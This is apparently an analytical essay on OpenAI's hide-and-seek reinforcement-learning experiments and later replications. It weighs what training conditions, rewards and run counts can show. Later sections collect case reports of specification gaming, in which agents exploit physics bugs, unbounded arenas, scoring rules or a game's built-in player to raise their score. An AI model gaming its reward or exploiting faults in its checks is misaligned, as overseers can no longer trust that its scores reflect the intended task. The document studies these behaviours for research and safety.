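Jaśkowski was right about the methods, since OpenAI used the same algorithms and training infrastructure as for its Dota agents. Mordatch's answer, which concerns the task, goes a little too far. The designers supplied the boxes and ramps, and the agents, whose only aim was to score, worked out how to use them. OpenAI also found that, even after a small amount of further training, the agents could not use their skill at moving objects in other contexts.

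Hide-and-seek has an advantage over Dota, though, for studying where unforeseen strategies come from. Its reward can be stated in one sentence and its arena holds at most eleven movable objects, so an outsider can work out why each strategy defeats the one before it.

### Order, timing and cause

The training record is good evidence of the order in which the strategies appeared, and of roughly when, but three runs are a small sample. If only half of all possible runs followed the published order, three in a row would still do so one time in eight. The starting point also depends on the researchers' earlier decision to change the environment, after hiders in an early build won every game by what Dharna and colleagues describe as running away forever.

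The record is much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI argues that each new strategy put pressure on the other team to find the next, and the timing supports this better for some stages than for others. Ramp locking followed ramp use within about 10 million episodes. If ramp locking had been equally likely to appear at any point in the 458 million episodes, it would have had only about a 2% chance of falling in that window. Box surfing appeared 270 million episodes after ramp locking. That window covers more than half of the record, so an unrelated discovery could easily have fallen inside it.

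The rules of the game make it plausible that the seekers learned surfing because the hiders had put the ramps out of reach, since the detour with a box is worthwhile only then. But the training run cannot show what the seekers would have learned if the hiders had left the ramps alone.

It is also unclear whether the hiders' forts led the seekers to use ramps. Ramp use came after forts, and a fort gives seekers an obvious reason to climb, but a ramp might also help them get over the arena's fixed walls and rooms. Perhaps the seekers just needed 100 million episodes to master ramps and would have done so even against hiders that only ran. To find out, researchers would have to stop the hiders from learning at the running stage and keep training the seekers.

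*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) describes a simpler game in which the researchers trained only the hider. The seeker followed a fixed rule, moving towards the hider at three-quarters of the hider's speed whenever it could see the hider. A new way of hiding therefore could not be a response to a change in the seeker's strategy. The researchers then intervened in the game to find out what caused different behaviours.

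## Experiments that changed the training conditions and the reward

The standard hider in *Visual Hide and Seek* learned to turn away from the slower seeker and run, and it avoided capture for a full 1,000-step game in 45% of tests. The researchers then trained a new hider at half the speed, which made it slower than the seeker. This hider favoured places where an obstacle was in view and neither player could see the other. The researchers concluded that hiders learn to use their surroundings when they can't rely on speed.

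The change in speed altered how the hider played, but hiding behind obstacles did little to help it survive. The slow hider lasted 73 steps on average, against 46 for one that acted at random, and it survived the whole game in only 1% of tests.

Baker and colleagues made changes of this sort to their own game, where both sides learn. Some of their experiments kept the reward the same and changed only the training conditions. These experiments are also relevant to questions about the reward, because any difference in strategy must have come from something other than a change in the reward.

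### Batch size and the count of 132 million episodes

Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, which was normally 64,000 stretches of play of ten time steps each, and recorded how long the agents took to reach ramp locking, the fourth stage. With the standard batch, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. With larger batches, they took less time but only slightly fewer episodes. Batches of 32,000 needed about as many episodes as the standard ones. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage.

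The paper describes these small-batch runs as never converging. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that they did not reach stage four within their allotted episodes. The cautious wording is better, since the main experiment went 270 million episodes without a new strategy before box surfing appeared.

Useful accidents are rare, which is one likely reason for the failure. Suppose a hider stumbles on a ramp defence once in every 10,000 stretches of play. A batch of 64,000 stretches would then contain about six examples on average, while a batch of 8,000 would contain 0.8, and 45% of these smaller batches would contain none. An update based on a batch without examples can undo what the agents learned from the previous update.

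The 132.3 million episodes in the comparison of batch sizes are compatible with the main experiment's figure of about 110 million, which is the sum of rounded intervals of 25, 75 and 10 million. Different random starts or a stricter test of when the hiders have mastered the defence could explain the gap of a fifth. A difference in computing speed is less likely to explain it, because 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours is about 1,080 per second, close to the rate of the five-day run.

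*SRL* (2023) presents a system for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors, and its developers reran hide-and-seek with the 2019 settings. The agents went through the same first four stages and reached ramp locking up to five times faster, in fewer games as well as fewer hours. The developers credit this partly to training on fresher data. Their smallest batch held 320,000 time steps (32,000 stretches of ten), the same size as the smallest batch that had worked for Baker and colleagues. Yi Wu worked on both projects, so the rerun is not fully independent. It also stops before box surfing.

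### Less varied worlds

Baker and colleagues also reduced the variety of teams, boxes and layouts in the standard game without changing the reward. Some of the less varied worlds produced four stages instead of six, and others produced only two. The hiders sometimes used a cruder strategy, such as running away with a box as a moving shield.

The reward formula alone cannot explain the six stages, because under the same formula hiders learned to lock every box in one environment and got no further than the second stage in another.

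Varied layouts probably help because a few of them make a skill easy to discover. For example, if seekers could discover climbing only when a ramp started beside a wall with hiders behind it, and this were true of one layout in 200, a million games with random layouts would include about 5,000 in which they could discover it. A single fixed layout would almost certainly be one of the other 199, in which they could not.

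The size of the arena should matter for the same reason, because an agent in a larger arena is less likely to bring the right object to the right place by accident. *SRL* reports a test in an arena of double the size, where agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp locking with the same computing resources. But the episodes were no longer than before, so the hiders also had to cover more ground in the same preparation phase. The slower progress may reflect a harder task as well as rarer accidents.

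Rules that a designer could easily regard as minor also affected the speed of learning. Baker and colleagues found that training could need far more experience if they changed the minimum number of elongated boxes, or if they gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared with its team.

### The quadrant map

Baker and colleagues ran some experiments on a smaller map, which they called the quadrant. It has a room with one or two doors in one corner, and the agents have two boxes and one ramp. The hiders can lock the boxes but not the ramp.

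The first three stages resembled those of the main game. The seekers chased the hiders, then the hiders learned to block the doors with boxes, and then the seekers learned to use the ramp to get over the walls. In the fourth stage, the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors, because they could not lock it. Hiders in the main game sometimes took ramps into their forts too, but they could also lock them in place.

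When locking was unavailable, the hiders found another action that had the same effect on the seekers. This is fairly good evidence that hiders defend against ramps because ramps lose them points, and not because they have a general habit of locking things. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages on a quadrant map with two hiders, one seeker and one box.

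Baker and colleagues used the quadrant to test how much information the critic needs to predict the remaining reward. In the standard set-up, the critic receives information about every object and agent in the arena, including those the agent can't see. The policy doesn't receive this information, and the agents don't need the critic after training. When the researchers restricted the critic to what the agent could observe, training stalled at ramp use, the third stage, with the same amount of compute.

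A hider behind a blocked door can't see whether a seeker is outside with the ramp. If the position is worth +30 when the ramp is out of the seekers' reach and −30 when a seeker has it, a critic with full information can predict either value correctly. A critic limited to the hider's observations that assigns both cases equal probability predicts 0 each time, so its errors mix the effect of the hider's actions with facts the hider couldn't know. The defence against ramps is hard to learn under these conditions because the hider has to act long before it benefits.

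A network that combined information about objects more simply still went through the same stages, but more slowly. Removing the critic's extra information did more harm than simplifying the network.

### Where the boxes and ramps start

In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) trained agents in the quadrant again, with many more runs. Both researchers were at OpenAI, and Kanitscheider had worked on the 2019 paper. They widened the map from 6 to 9 metres and lengthened the episodes from 80 to 160 steps, but kept the usual team reward for hiders and seekers.

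In Kanitscheider and Edwards's baseline, the boxes and the ramp started at random places within the permitted areas. In the other conditions, a second learner, the teacher, chose the starting places. The teacher's own reward was high when the game seemed to offer something new to learn. One version of the teacher got a higher reward when the critic's predictions were wrong, another when two separately trained critics made different predictions, and a third when the agent's policy differed from that of a network learning to imitate it. Kanitscheider and Edwards trained at least eight runs in each condition.

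| Who chose the starting places | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached the ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher rewarded for disagreement between policies | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher rewarded for disagreement between critics | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher rewarded for errors of the critic | 100% | 100% |

The researchers tested all the agents on games with random starting places, so a teacher could not improve the results by picking easy games. If the top and bottom rows each had eight runs, the counts for the ramp defence were 2 out of 8 and 8 out of 8. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

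This is the best-controlled evidence that training conditions decide which strategies agents find. It also shows that the sequence of stages can be unreliable. With random starting places, three runs out of four never found the fourth stage, though they differed from the successful runs only in their random seeds. A researcher who trained only three such runs would have a 42% chance of seeing no ramp defence, and might conclude that the game or the reward did not support one.

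Other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The average learning curve of the first five runs differed significantly from that of the other five (p = 0.0016). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), later work on Atari video games found that, more than half the time, comparisons based on five runs per game reported an improvement where there was none.

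Most of Baker and colleagues' plots show three runs. Their larger differences, such as six stages versus two, are less likely to be due to chance than a small gap between two average scores. But the quadrant runs show that whole stages can also appear or fail to appear by chance.

### Curiosity in place of opponents

Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to use the objects without playing hide-and-seek. They replaced the team reward with a curiosity reward, which an agent receives for reaching situations it has rarely been in. The program counts how often each situation has occurred, and a common formula for the reward is 1/√N, where N is the count. The reward is then 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth.

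The designer still has to decide what counts as a situation. The first version used only the boxes' positions on the floor, so agents could earn the bonus only by moving boxes to new places, and they did so consistently. When the researchers added the boxes' rotations and speeds, and then everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, the agents moved the boxes much less.

This happens because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of boxes. On a floor with 100 cells, one box has 100 possible positions and three boxes have a million combinations. Once rotations, speeds and the agent's own position are included, nearly every moment is new, so an agent can earn almost the same bonus by wandering as by pushing a box. A more advanced method of rewarding novelty, designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better.

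OpenAI wrote that agents trained with a curiosity reward moved objects in a seemingly undirected way, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. As simulated worlds become more complex, OpenAI expects competition to work better than curiosity for teaching agents skills that matter to people.

Replacing the hide-and-seek reward with a curiosity reward also removed the pressure from opponents. Baker and colleagues also started the curious agents and the objects in one quarter of the arena, to leave the agents somewhere to explore. The results show only that a general reward for novelty didn't lead to shelters in this arena. They don't separate the effect of the hiding reward from that of opponents who keep improving. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the hiding reward and the boxes but using seekers that follow a fixed rule, as *Visual Hide and Seek* does.

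### Five tests of what the agents had learned

An agent that builds a fort may have learned something general about objects, or only a routine for hide-and-seek. To find out which, Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with others that had first trained with a curiosity reward and with agents that started from scratch.

In the counting task, the agent watches boxes disappear to the left or right and has to predict how many went each way. Two tasks require navigation. In one, the agent must find a box in an unfamiliar set of rooms, lock it and return to where it started. In the other, it must lock several boxes in an order it has to discover. The two building tasks are to put boxes on marked places and to build a shelter around a cylinder.

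The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of the five tasks: the two locking tasks and the one with marked places. They did slightly worse at counting. In the shelter task, they performed as well as the others in the end but learned a little more slowly, even though they had spent most of their training building shelters.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the gains came from reusing the network's representation of objects, and that reusing a whole skill is much harder. They also tested policies saved at different stages of training. Later policies did better at navigation tasks, which suggests better memory, but performance on building tasks did not track progress in the game.

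Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work is meant to imitate evolution, which fits agents to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The shelter task fits the first description better, although the niche was fairly broad, since the agents coped with random layouts. Mordatch told Quanta that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

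The agents in *AgentGarten* did not learn through millions of games of self-play. In one highlighted game, a seeker leapt from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. This looks more like the second ability in Toussaint's question, but it is only one game, and there is no count of how often seekers recovered from a failed attempt.

### Rewarding a hider for staying out of sight

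In *Visual Hide and Seek*, the standard hider earns 0.001 for every step it survives and loses 1 if the seeker catches it. The researchers trained another hider that also earned 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in view. This change looks helpful, because a hider that stays out of sight should be harder to catch.

The extra term can reverse which of two strategies scores higher. A step in view now earns nothing, because the penalty cancels the reward for surviving, and a step out of sight earns 0.002. Suppose one hider runs in full view for 900 steps before the seeker catches it, and another stays out of sight for 450 steps before it is caught. Under the standard reward, the runner scores −0.1 and the other hider −0.55. With the extra term, the runner scores −1 and the other −0.1.

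The hider survived to the end in 19% of games, down from 45%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the internal activity of the hider's network, whether the seeker could see the hider at that moment. Its accuracy rose from 75% with the standard hider to 95% with the extra reward.

The same term had a different effect on a hider that could accelerate to higher speeds.

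| Hider | Survived the whole game | Accuracy in detecting whether it was in view |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 75% |
| Standard, with the visibility reward | 19% | 95% |
| Faster | 34% | 78% |
| Faster, with the visibility reward | 33% | 63% |

For the faster hider, the visibility reward made almost no difference to survival, and the classifier's accuracy fell instead of rising. The effect of a reward therefore depends on what the agent can do. Rewarding invisibility may have made hiders more aware of being seen in the first two rows, but the last two rows show that it doesn't do so in general.

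The researchers tested each hider in about 100 games, which is enough to show that these particular hiders differed in survival, since a gap between 45% and 19% is too large to be luck in the games. But testing one trained hider many times reveals little about what a second training run under the same reward would produce. The reversal for the faster hider might be a real interaction between speed and reward, or the result of one unusual training run.

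### Food and fences

Baker and colleagues made a larger change to the reward by adding food to hide-and-seek. In one version, the food moved within a square region of the arena. When the region was small, the hiders built their fort around it so they could eat out of view. When the region's sides were a quarter as long as the arena's, the hiders ignored the food.

Under the ordinary reward, every hider gets two points fewer for a step when one of them is in view than for a step when all are hidden. If a pellet of food adds 3 points, a trip to fetch it gains one point overall when the hider is in view for one step, but loses one when it is in view for two. Food outside a fort is therefore rarely worth fetching, so its value depends on whether the hiders can enclose it. A square with sides a quarter as long as the arena's has a perimeter equal to one side of the arena, which is a lot of wall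 to build from a few boxes before the seekers can move.

The contrast between the regions supports the idea that hiders build where doing so increases their reward, since they used the same skill in a new place when it was rewarded there. It is less clear why they ignored the food in the larger region. Enclosing it may not have been worth the effort, or the agents may never have tried a fort that large. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by starting some games with the large fort already built. If the hiders then stayed inside and ate, that would suggest they had ignored the food because they had never tried such a fort.

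In another version, the food-protection game, the designers expected the hiders to protect the food with a large fort. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not move during the preparation phase, into a corner and boxed them in.

Each pellet was worth +3, so a team that eats 50 collects 150 points from food. Seekers shut in a corner can't eat any, so they collect 0. A fort with no gaps around the food would also keep them from eating, but it takes more material. Suppose the food covers a square with sides of 6 metres, and two seekers fit into a square with sides of 2 metres. The fort needs 24 metres of wall, while the pen needs 4 because the corner supplies the other two sides.

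None of the six stages in the main experiment involves trapping seekers, although the seekers are just as helpless during its preparation phase. In the ordinary game, the hiders need to enclose only themselves, and a small fort is enough. With food, they had something larger to protect, so enclosing the opponents became relatively less work. The change of reward is therefore a plausible cause of the new strategy.

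The reward gave the hiders a reason to keep the seekers from the food, and the rules made a pen the easy way to do it. The seekers could not act during the preparation phase, but other agents could still push them. If the designers had fixed the seekers to the floor and left the reward unchanged, the hiders would have had to find another solution, perhaps the expected fort.

The same difficulty applies to the boundary of the play area. Dharna and colleagues point out that when hiders in an early build ran away forever, the researchers changed both the reward and the environment to stop them. The hiders did stop, but we can't tell from this which of the two changes was necessary.

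Baker and colleagues also report three variants of the boundary penalty, with sample counts of 35, 70 and 140 billion. The penalty may not explain this fourfold spread, because *SRL* reports differences of up to a factor of five in how quickly agents reached ramp locking with the same reward. A convincing comparison would need several runs for each penalty on the same training system.

### What a handful of runs can establish

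A single run can prove some claims about a reward. The boxed-in seekers prove that the food-protection reward, under those rules, allows a strategy the designers had not expected, even if a hundred more runs never produced it again. Similarly, one reliable case of the same reward leading to two stages in one world and six in another refutes the idea that the reward determines the strategy.

Claims about what a reward usually produces need many more runs. Suppose hiders trap seekers in all three runs trained with food and in none of the three trained without it. If the food made no difference, chance would still put all three trapping runs in the food group one time in 20. With eight runs in each group, a split that clean would happen by chance about one time in 13,000.

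The later experiments provide more evidence about the training conditions than about the reward. *SRL* and *AutoDIME* both kept the hide-and-seek reward, so they add no runs to the food games. Each also involved a researcher from the 2019 team. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, did change the reward, but their agents could fly and earned points for closing doors and windows. Their hiders' barricades are therefore little evidence of whether agents build when they are rewarded only for hiding. The paper also compares its 2.3 million training steps with 25 million steps for OpenAI's hiders, but OpenAI's figure was 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps.

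The claim that extra food made hiders trap seekers rests on one laboratory's work. A direct test would run the food-protection game with and without the food reward, and in each case with seekers that hiders can push and seekers they can't. Eight runs of each of these four versions would show whether the trap depends on the reward, the pushing rule, or the combination of the two.

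## Case reports of glitches in hide-and-seek and in evolution

Box surfing was one of four glitches that OpenAI illustrated in its 2019 announcement, and the technology news site Packt Hub reprinted the captions. In the other three, hiders ran away endlessly with a box, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena, and seekers used a ramp and a wall to launch themselves into the air. These are case reports, which describe a behaviour without counting the runs in which it did not occur, so they can't show how common a glitch was. They do contain enough detail to work out why each behaviour raised the score.

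### Hiders that ran away

Hiders that were not penalised for leaving the play area learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run with it endlessly, according to a caption that Packt Hub reprinted.

The box hid the hiders, since a hider that grips a box between itself and the seekers and then backs away stays covered for as long as it holds on. Running alone would not have hidden them, because the rules Baker and colleagues give don't limit how far an agent can see.

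Dragging a box slows a hider down, but the preparation phase makes up for this. A hider can move during all 240 steps of an episode, and a seeker during only 144. If both start from the same place and run in a straight line, the hider stays ahead as long as it drags the box at 60% of the seeker's speed or more. If every hider does this, each earns the maximum reward of +144, so building a fort can't earn them more. In a closed arena, the hider soon reaches a wall, and the seekers can walk around the box.

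The documented repair is the −10 penalty for going too far outside the play area.

Dharna and colleagues give a different account, in which the first builds of the game had no boundaries. The hiders grabbed a wall, ran backwards with it and "would always win". The researchers then added both walls around the arena and the penalty, which Dharna and colleagues presume was a backup in case agents got past the walls. They also describe the penalty as depending on how far an agent strayed, whereas Baker and colleagues give a single value.

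The "wall" may just be an elongated box. The disagreement between "rare" and "always" matters more, though both could be true. Hiders might learn to run endlessly in only one training run in 20, but then win every game in that run. Or the accounts may describe different builds. On an endless plane, any hider that backs away with a box will escape, but in an arena with walls and no penalty, hiders first have to find a way out.

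The 2019 caption is better evidence about frequency, since the team that ran the experiment wrote it at the time. The 2026 account adds the detail about the missing boundaries. Neither gives a number of runs. A researcher could easily test whether the walls or the penalty stopped the running by switching on one without the other, since the environment's program adds physical objects and reward rules separately.

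### Ramps through the wall and seekers in the air

Hiders also learned to get rid of the ramps. Dharna and colleagues explain that hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, and it went through the wall and out of reach. The likely cause is that physics engines commonly let two bodies overlap slightly and then apply a force to separate them. If a hider keeps pushing a ramp that is wedged in a corner, the overlap may grow until the force drives the ramp out on the far side.

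A seeker needs a ramp to climb into a fort or onto a box. Unlike locking the ramps, removing both would therefore also protect the hiders from surfing.

Baker and colleagues describe a boundary penalty for agents that leave the play area, so a hider that stays inside while pushing a ramp out is not penalised. Dharna and colleagues describe a fix for endless running but none for the lost ramps. A designer could thicken the walls or penalise the hiders whenever a ramp ends up outside.

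Only the captions describe the seekers' glitch. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A seeker in the air may see over a fort's wall or land inside the fort, and every step with a hider in view earns each seeker +1.

This one may not have broken the laws of physics. A real ball that rolls up a ramp fast enough also leaves the ground. If it turns all its speed v into height, it rises by v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 4 metres per second, that is about 0.8 metres. A seeker could go somewhat higher by pushing itself along while on the ramp, and any height beyond that would have to come from an error in the contact forces. The caption gives no speeds or heights and mentions no fix.

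### Creatures that fell, twitched and shrank

Simulated creatures had exploited faulty contact forces 25 years earlier, in work that the computer scientist Karl Sims published in 1994. The creatures' bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks turned their joints. An evolutionary algorithm varied the bodies and networks together. Lehman and colleagues collected several stories about what went wrong.

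To evolve creatures that could move on land, Sims used their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

Falling is easier to evolve than walking. When a rigid tower 10 metres tall tips over, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, for an average of 0.5 metres per second over the trial. An 11-metre tower averages 0.55. Selection can therefore favour each small increase in height from the start, whereas a leg is of little use until several joints move in a coordinated way. Sims fixed this by letting each creature use up the energy of its starting position before scoring began.

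A later experiment shows that fixing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced motionless towers. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy head. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

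Gravity worked correctly in both cases, and the creatures exploited the scoring. Sims's swimming creatures instead exploited the simulator's arithmetic. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. This assumption is nearly true for slow movements but badly wrong for fast ones.

The error is easy to calculate for a weight on a spring. With the basic Euler method, each time step multiplies the weight's energy by

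1 + h²ω²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight swings. The true factor is 1, since nothing is adding energy. If hω is 0.01, a thousand steps increase the energy by about a tenth. If the weight swings ten times as fast, a thousand steps multiply the energy by about 21,000. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the free energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

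Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a fault in the collision code. If they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw them into the air. Sims patched both faults, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that used a rule of thumb to save computing time. The simulator treated robots with many cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them longer steps.

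Long steps helped because the simulator checked for contact with the ground only once per step. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre into the floor during a 1-millisecond step and 10 millimetres during a 10-millisecond step. The simulator then pushed the cell back up. If that push works like a spring, its energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step supplies 100 times as much energy. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

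The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. As with OpenAI's walls and penalty, the report doesn't show which of these changes were necessary.

### Walking up walls and crashing the opponent

In the video game *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives* (NERO), released in 2005, robots evolve as the game runs. Players put up walls around their robots to teach them to get around obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the program that ran the game's physics. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

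The tic-tac-toe case, which involved no physics, comes from a 1997 tournament in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin. The game was five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that output the coordinates of its next move, using an exponential function in its output units to cover a wide range of coordinates.

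The network evolved to open with a move extremely far away. It won many games because its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

An exponential output makes such moves easy to reach. An input of 5 gives a coordinate of about 148, and an input of 10 gives about 22,000. A board 148 squares wide has about 22,000 squares, but one 22,000 squares wide has about 485 million. At one byte per square, the larger board needs 485 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. Lehman and colleagues don't report a fix. The other students could have protected themselves by storing only the occupied squares.

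### Where the cases match

The table groups the cases by what each behaviour relied on.

| What the behaviour relied on | Hide-and-seek | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty contact between bodies | Hiders push ramps through a wall | Sims's jumping creatures, Cheney's soft robots |
| Space without a limit | Hiders run away behind a box | The distant tic-tac-toe move |
| A way over a wall | Seekers launch themselves off a ramp | NERO robots wiggle up walls |
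| An advantage from before the scoring | The hiders' head start | Sims's falling creatures |
| Errors that grow with the time step | – | Sims's swimming creatures, Cheney's soft robots |

The contact faults are the closest match, but they were useful for different reasons. Sims's and Cheney's creatures gained energy and moved faster, which would have raised their scores regardless of what other creatures did. Pushing a ramp through the wall helps the hiders only if the seekers have learned to use ramps. If the seekers just chase, it wastes preparation time. The theory of autocurricula therefore helps explain the hiders' glitch but not the soft robots'.

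Endless running and the distant tic-tac-toe move both depend on a world without edges. The seekers kept working normally and just couldn't see the hiders, whereas the tic-tac-toe programs crashed. The students could have rewritten their programs to handle the move, but seekers on an endless plane can't counter a hider with a large enough lead. Their training would stall, and a person would have to change the game.

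The seekers and the NERO robots both got over walls, but the similarity is superficial. Nobody has published enough about either glitch to show that the simulators failed in the same way. OpenAI also gave its agents ramps and regarded climbing over a wall as a legitimate strategy, while NERO's designers intended the robots to walk around walls.

A period without scoring can remove an exploit or make one possible. When Sims added one, his tall creatures could no longer exploit their height because they fell over before their movement counted. Hide-and-seek already had such a period, the hiders' head start, which made endless running possible because the hiders kept the distance they had gained.

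The last row has no entry for hide-and-seek, perhaps because nothing OpenAI's agents learned could change the simulator's time step. They were spheres of a fixed design, whereas Cheney's robots could alter the time step by evolving a different body. Box surfing has no close counterpart among these evolutionary cases. It relies only on the rule that an agent can push itself while it is off the ground, not on a numerical error.

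Dharna and colleagues also compare a trained robot's gait with an evolved one. Batra and colleagues were training a simulated humanoid to walk in as many different ways as possible, and they removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot's torso dropped too low. The robot fell over and slid along by pushing with its hips, so its feet hardly touched the ground. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier produced a gait in which a six-legged robot moved quickly on its back without using its feet.

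Dharna and colleagues take the likeness as support for the view that such creativity, and even mischief, is normal for AI agents. The support is weak because both programs searched for a wide variety of movements instead of a single best one, which would make odd gaits likely under either kind of search. The researchers also noticed the likeness after the fact. The 26 anecdotes in their collection and the 32 in the earlier one form 832 possible pairs, and a few of those would look alike in any case.

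### How the two collections were made

For the 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a selected submission became an author of the paper, so the stories are told by people who were involved in them.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts the stories into four categories. The first, misspecified fitness functions, covers cases in which the score differed from what the experimenter wanted, such as Sims's falling creatures and Krcah's jumpers. The second, unintended debugging, covers searches that exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware, including the twitching swimmers, the soft robots, NERO and the tic-tac-toe player. The other two categories contain successes in which evolution either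 exceeded the experimenters' expectations or converged with biology by arriving at solutions that also occur in nature.

Not all of the hide-and-seek exploits fit clearly into these categories. Pushing a ramp through a wall is a clear case of unintended debugging. Endless running is harder to classify. The designers left out a boundary they took for granted, but a plane without edges is not a fault in the physics, and the reward for staying hidden matched what they wanted.

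Dharna and colleagues present their 2026 collection as a sequel that covers more kinds of AI. Scientists recounted 16 of its 26 anecdotes first-hand for the paper. The other ten come from publications, interviews and blog posts, in some cases with further details from the researchers involved. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether an AI system would, for example, threaten someone, because the behaviour had to appear during work with a different aim. The stories are therefore better evidence about ordinary research, though they aren't a random sample of it.

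Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to write both collections, so the two are not independent. Baker and colleagues cite the first collection in their hide-and-seek paper and thank Clune for comments. Researchers who know these stories may be quicker to notice similar behaviour in their own experiments and to describe it in the same terms.

### What the stories leave out

Nobody counted the projects behind either collection, so neither can be used to estimate how often projects produce exploits. If the people who received the call had run 1,000 projects between them, 90 submissions would mean 9% of projects produced a story worth sending in. If they had run 100,000, the figure would be 0.09%. Many researchers with a story may also not have replied. Without project counts, the 32 stories from evolution and 26 mostly from other methods can't show which kind of search produces more exploits.

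The stories also had to be entertaining. Lehman and colleagues write that such anecdotes used to circulate as laughs in research groups and comic relief in talks. People are more likely to retell a story about a robot that somersaults instead of jumping than one about a robot that gains 2% from a rounding error, even if rounding errors are far more common. If each submission held one anecdote, the 2018 collection left out 58, which might have given a duller and more representative picture.

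Some exploits are never reported because nobody notices them. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, which delighted the experimenters, and the project might have been considered a success if an expert had not looked at the layouts. They were chaotic piles of angular rocks, and the expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

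A rising score can hide an exploit in reinforcement learning too. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about agents that fought small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents running outside the area where the learned policies controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them.

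Surprise also depends on what the observer knows. The expert on seismic data recognised at once what the experimenters had missed, and a specialist in numerical methods might have warned Sims about twitching beforehand. Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, but such a report doesn't show that the behaviour was hard to predict.

Memory is another possible source of error. The tic-tac-toe tournament took place 21 years before the collection appeared, and Sims's work was older still. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked, and Dharna and colleagues also set out to verify theirs. Even so, the 2026 version of the hide-and-seek anecdote uses "always" where OpenAI's 2019 caption used "in rare cases". Most of the older stories have no caption from the time to check against, and details such as how often something happened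 are easily lost in retelling.

### Why the authors collected them anyway

The soft robots show that selection can exploit a rule for choosing the time step, even though the number of experiments without such exploits is unknown. Lehman and colleagues also suggest that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. Their stories can't support that, because the collection includes only systems that surprised someone.

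Their main argument for collecting cases is that researchers tend to treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and leave it out of the paper, so the next group has to discover the same fault for itself. A written record shows which parts of an experiment are likely to fail and how others repaired them. A researcher who has read about the soft robots, for example, knows to test a simulator with unusually small bodies. The hide-and-seek case shows the need to check what happens at the edge of the arena. Dharna and colleagues have set up a public repository so that others can add cases. They also think the cases matter for safety, because people who know that systems get around constraints in unexpected ways can better anticipate it.

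Exploits can also be useful. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but almost at once it produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot. Feldt later developed theories about using evolutionary search to find bugs in software, which other researchers have since recognized as important early work in what is now called search-based software engineering.

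## Experiments with evolved robot groups and swarms

Most evolved robot swarms have no opponent, and their fitness function stays the same from the first generation to the last. Hide-and-seek is closer to competitive co-evolution. When a swarm without an opponent produces an unforeseen strategy, the strategy must come from the fitness function, the environment or the way the robots affect one another, rather than from a response to a rival's new move.

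Several of these studies also count their runs, so they show how often a strategy appeared, which the case reports of glitches do not.
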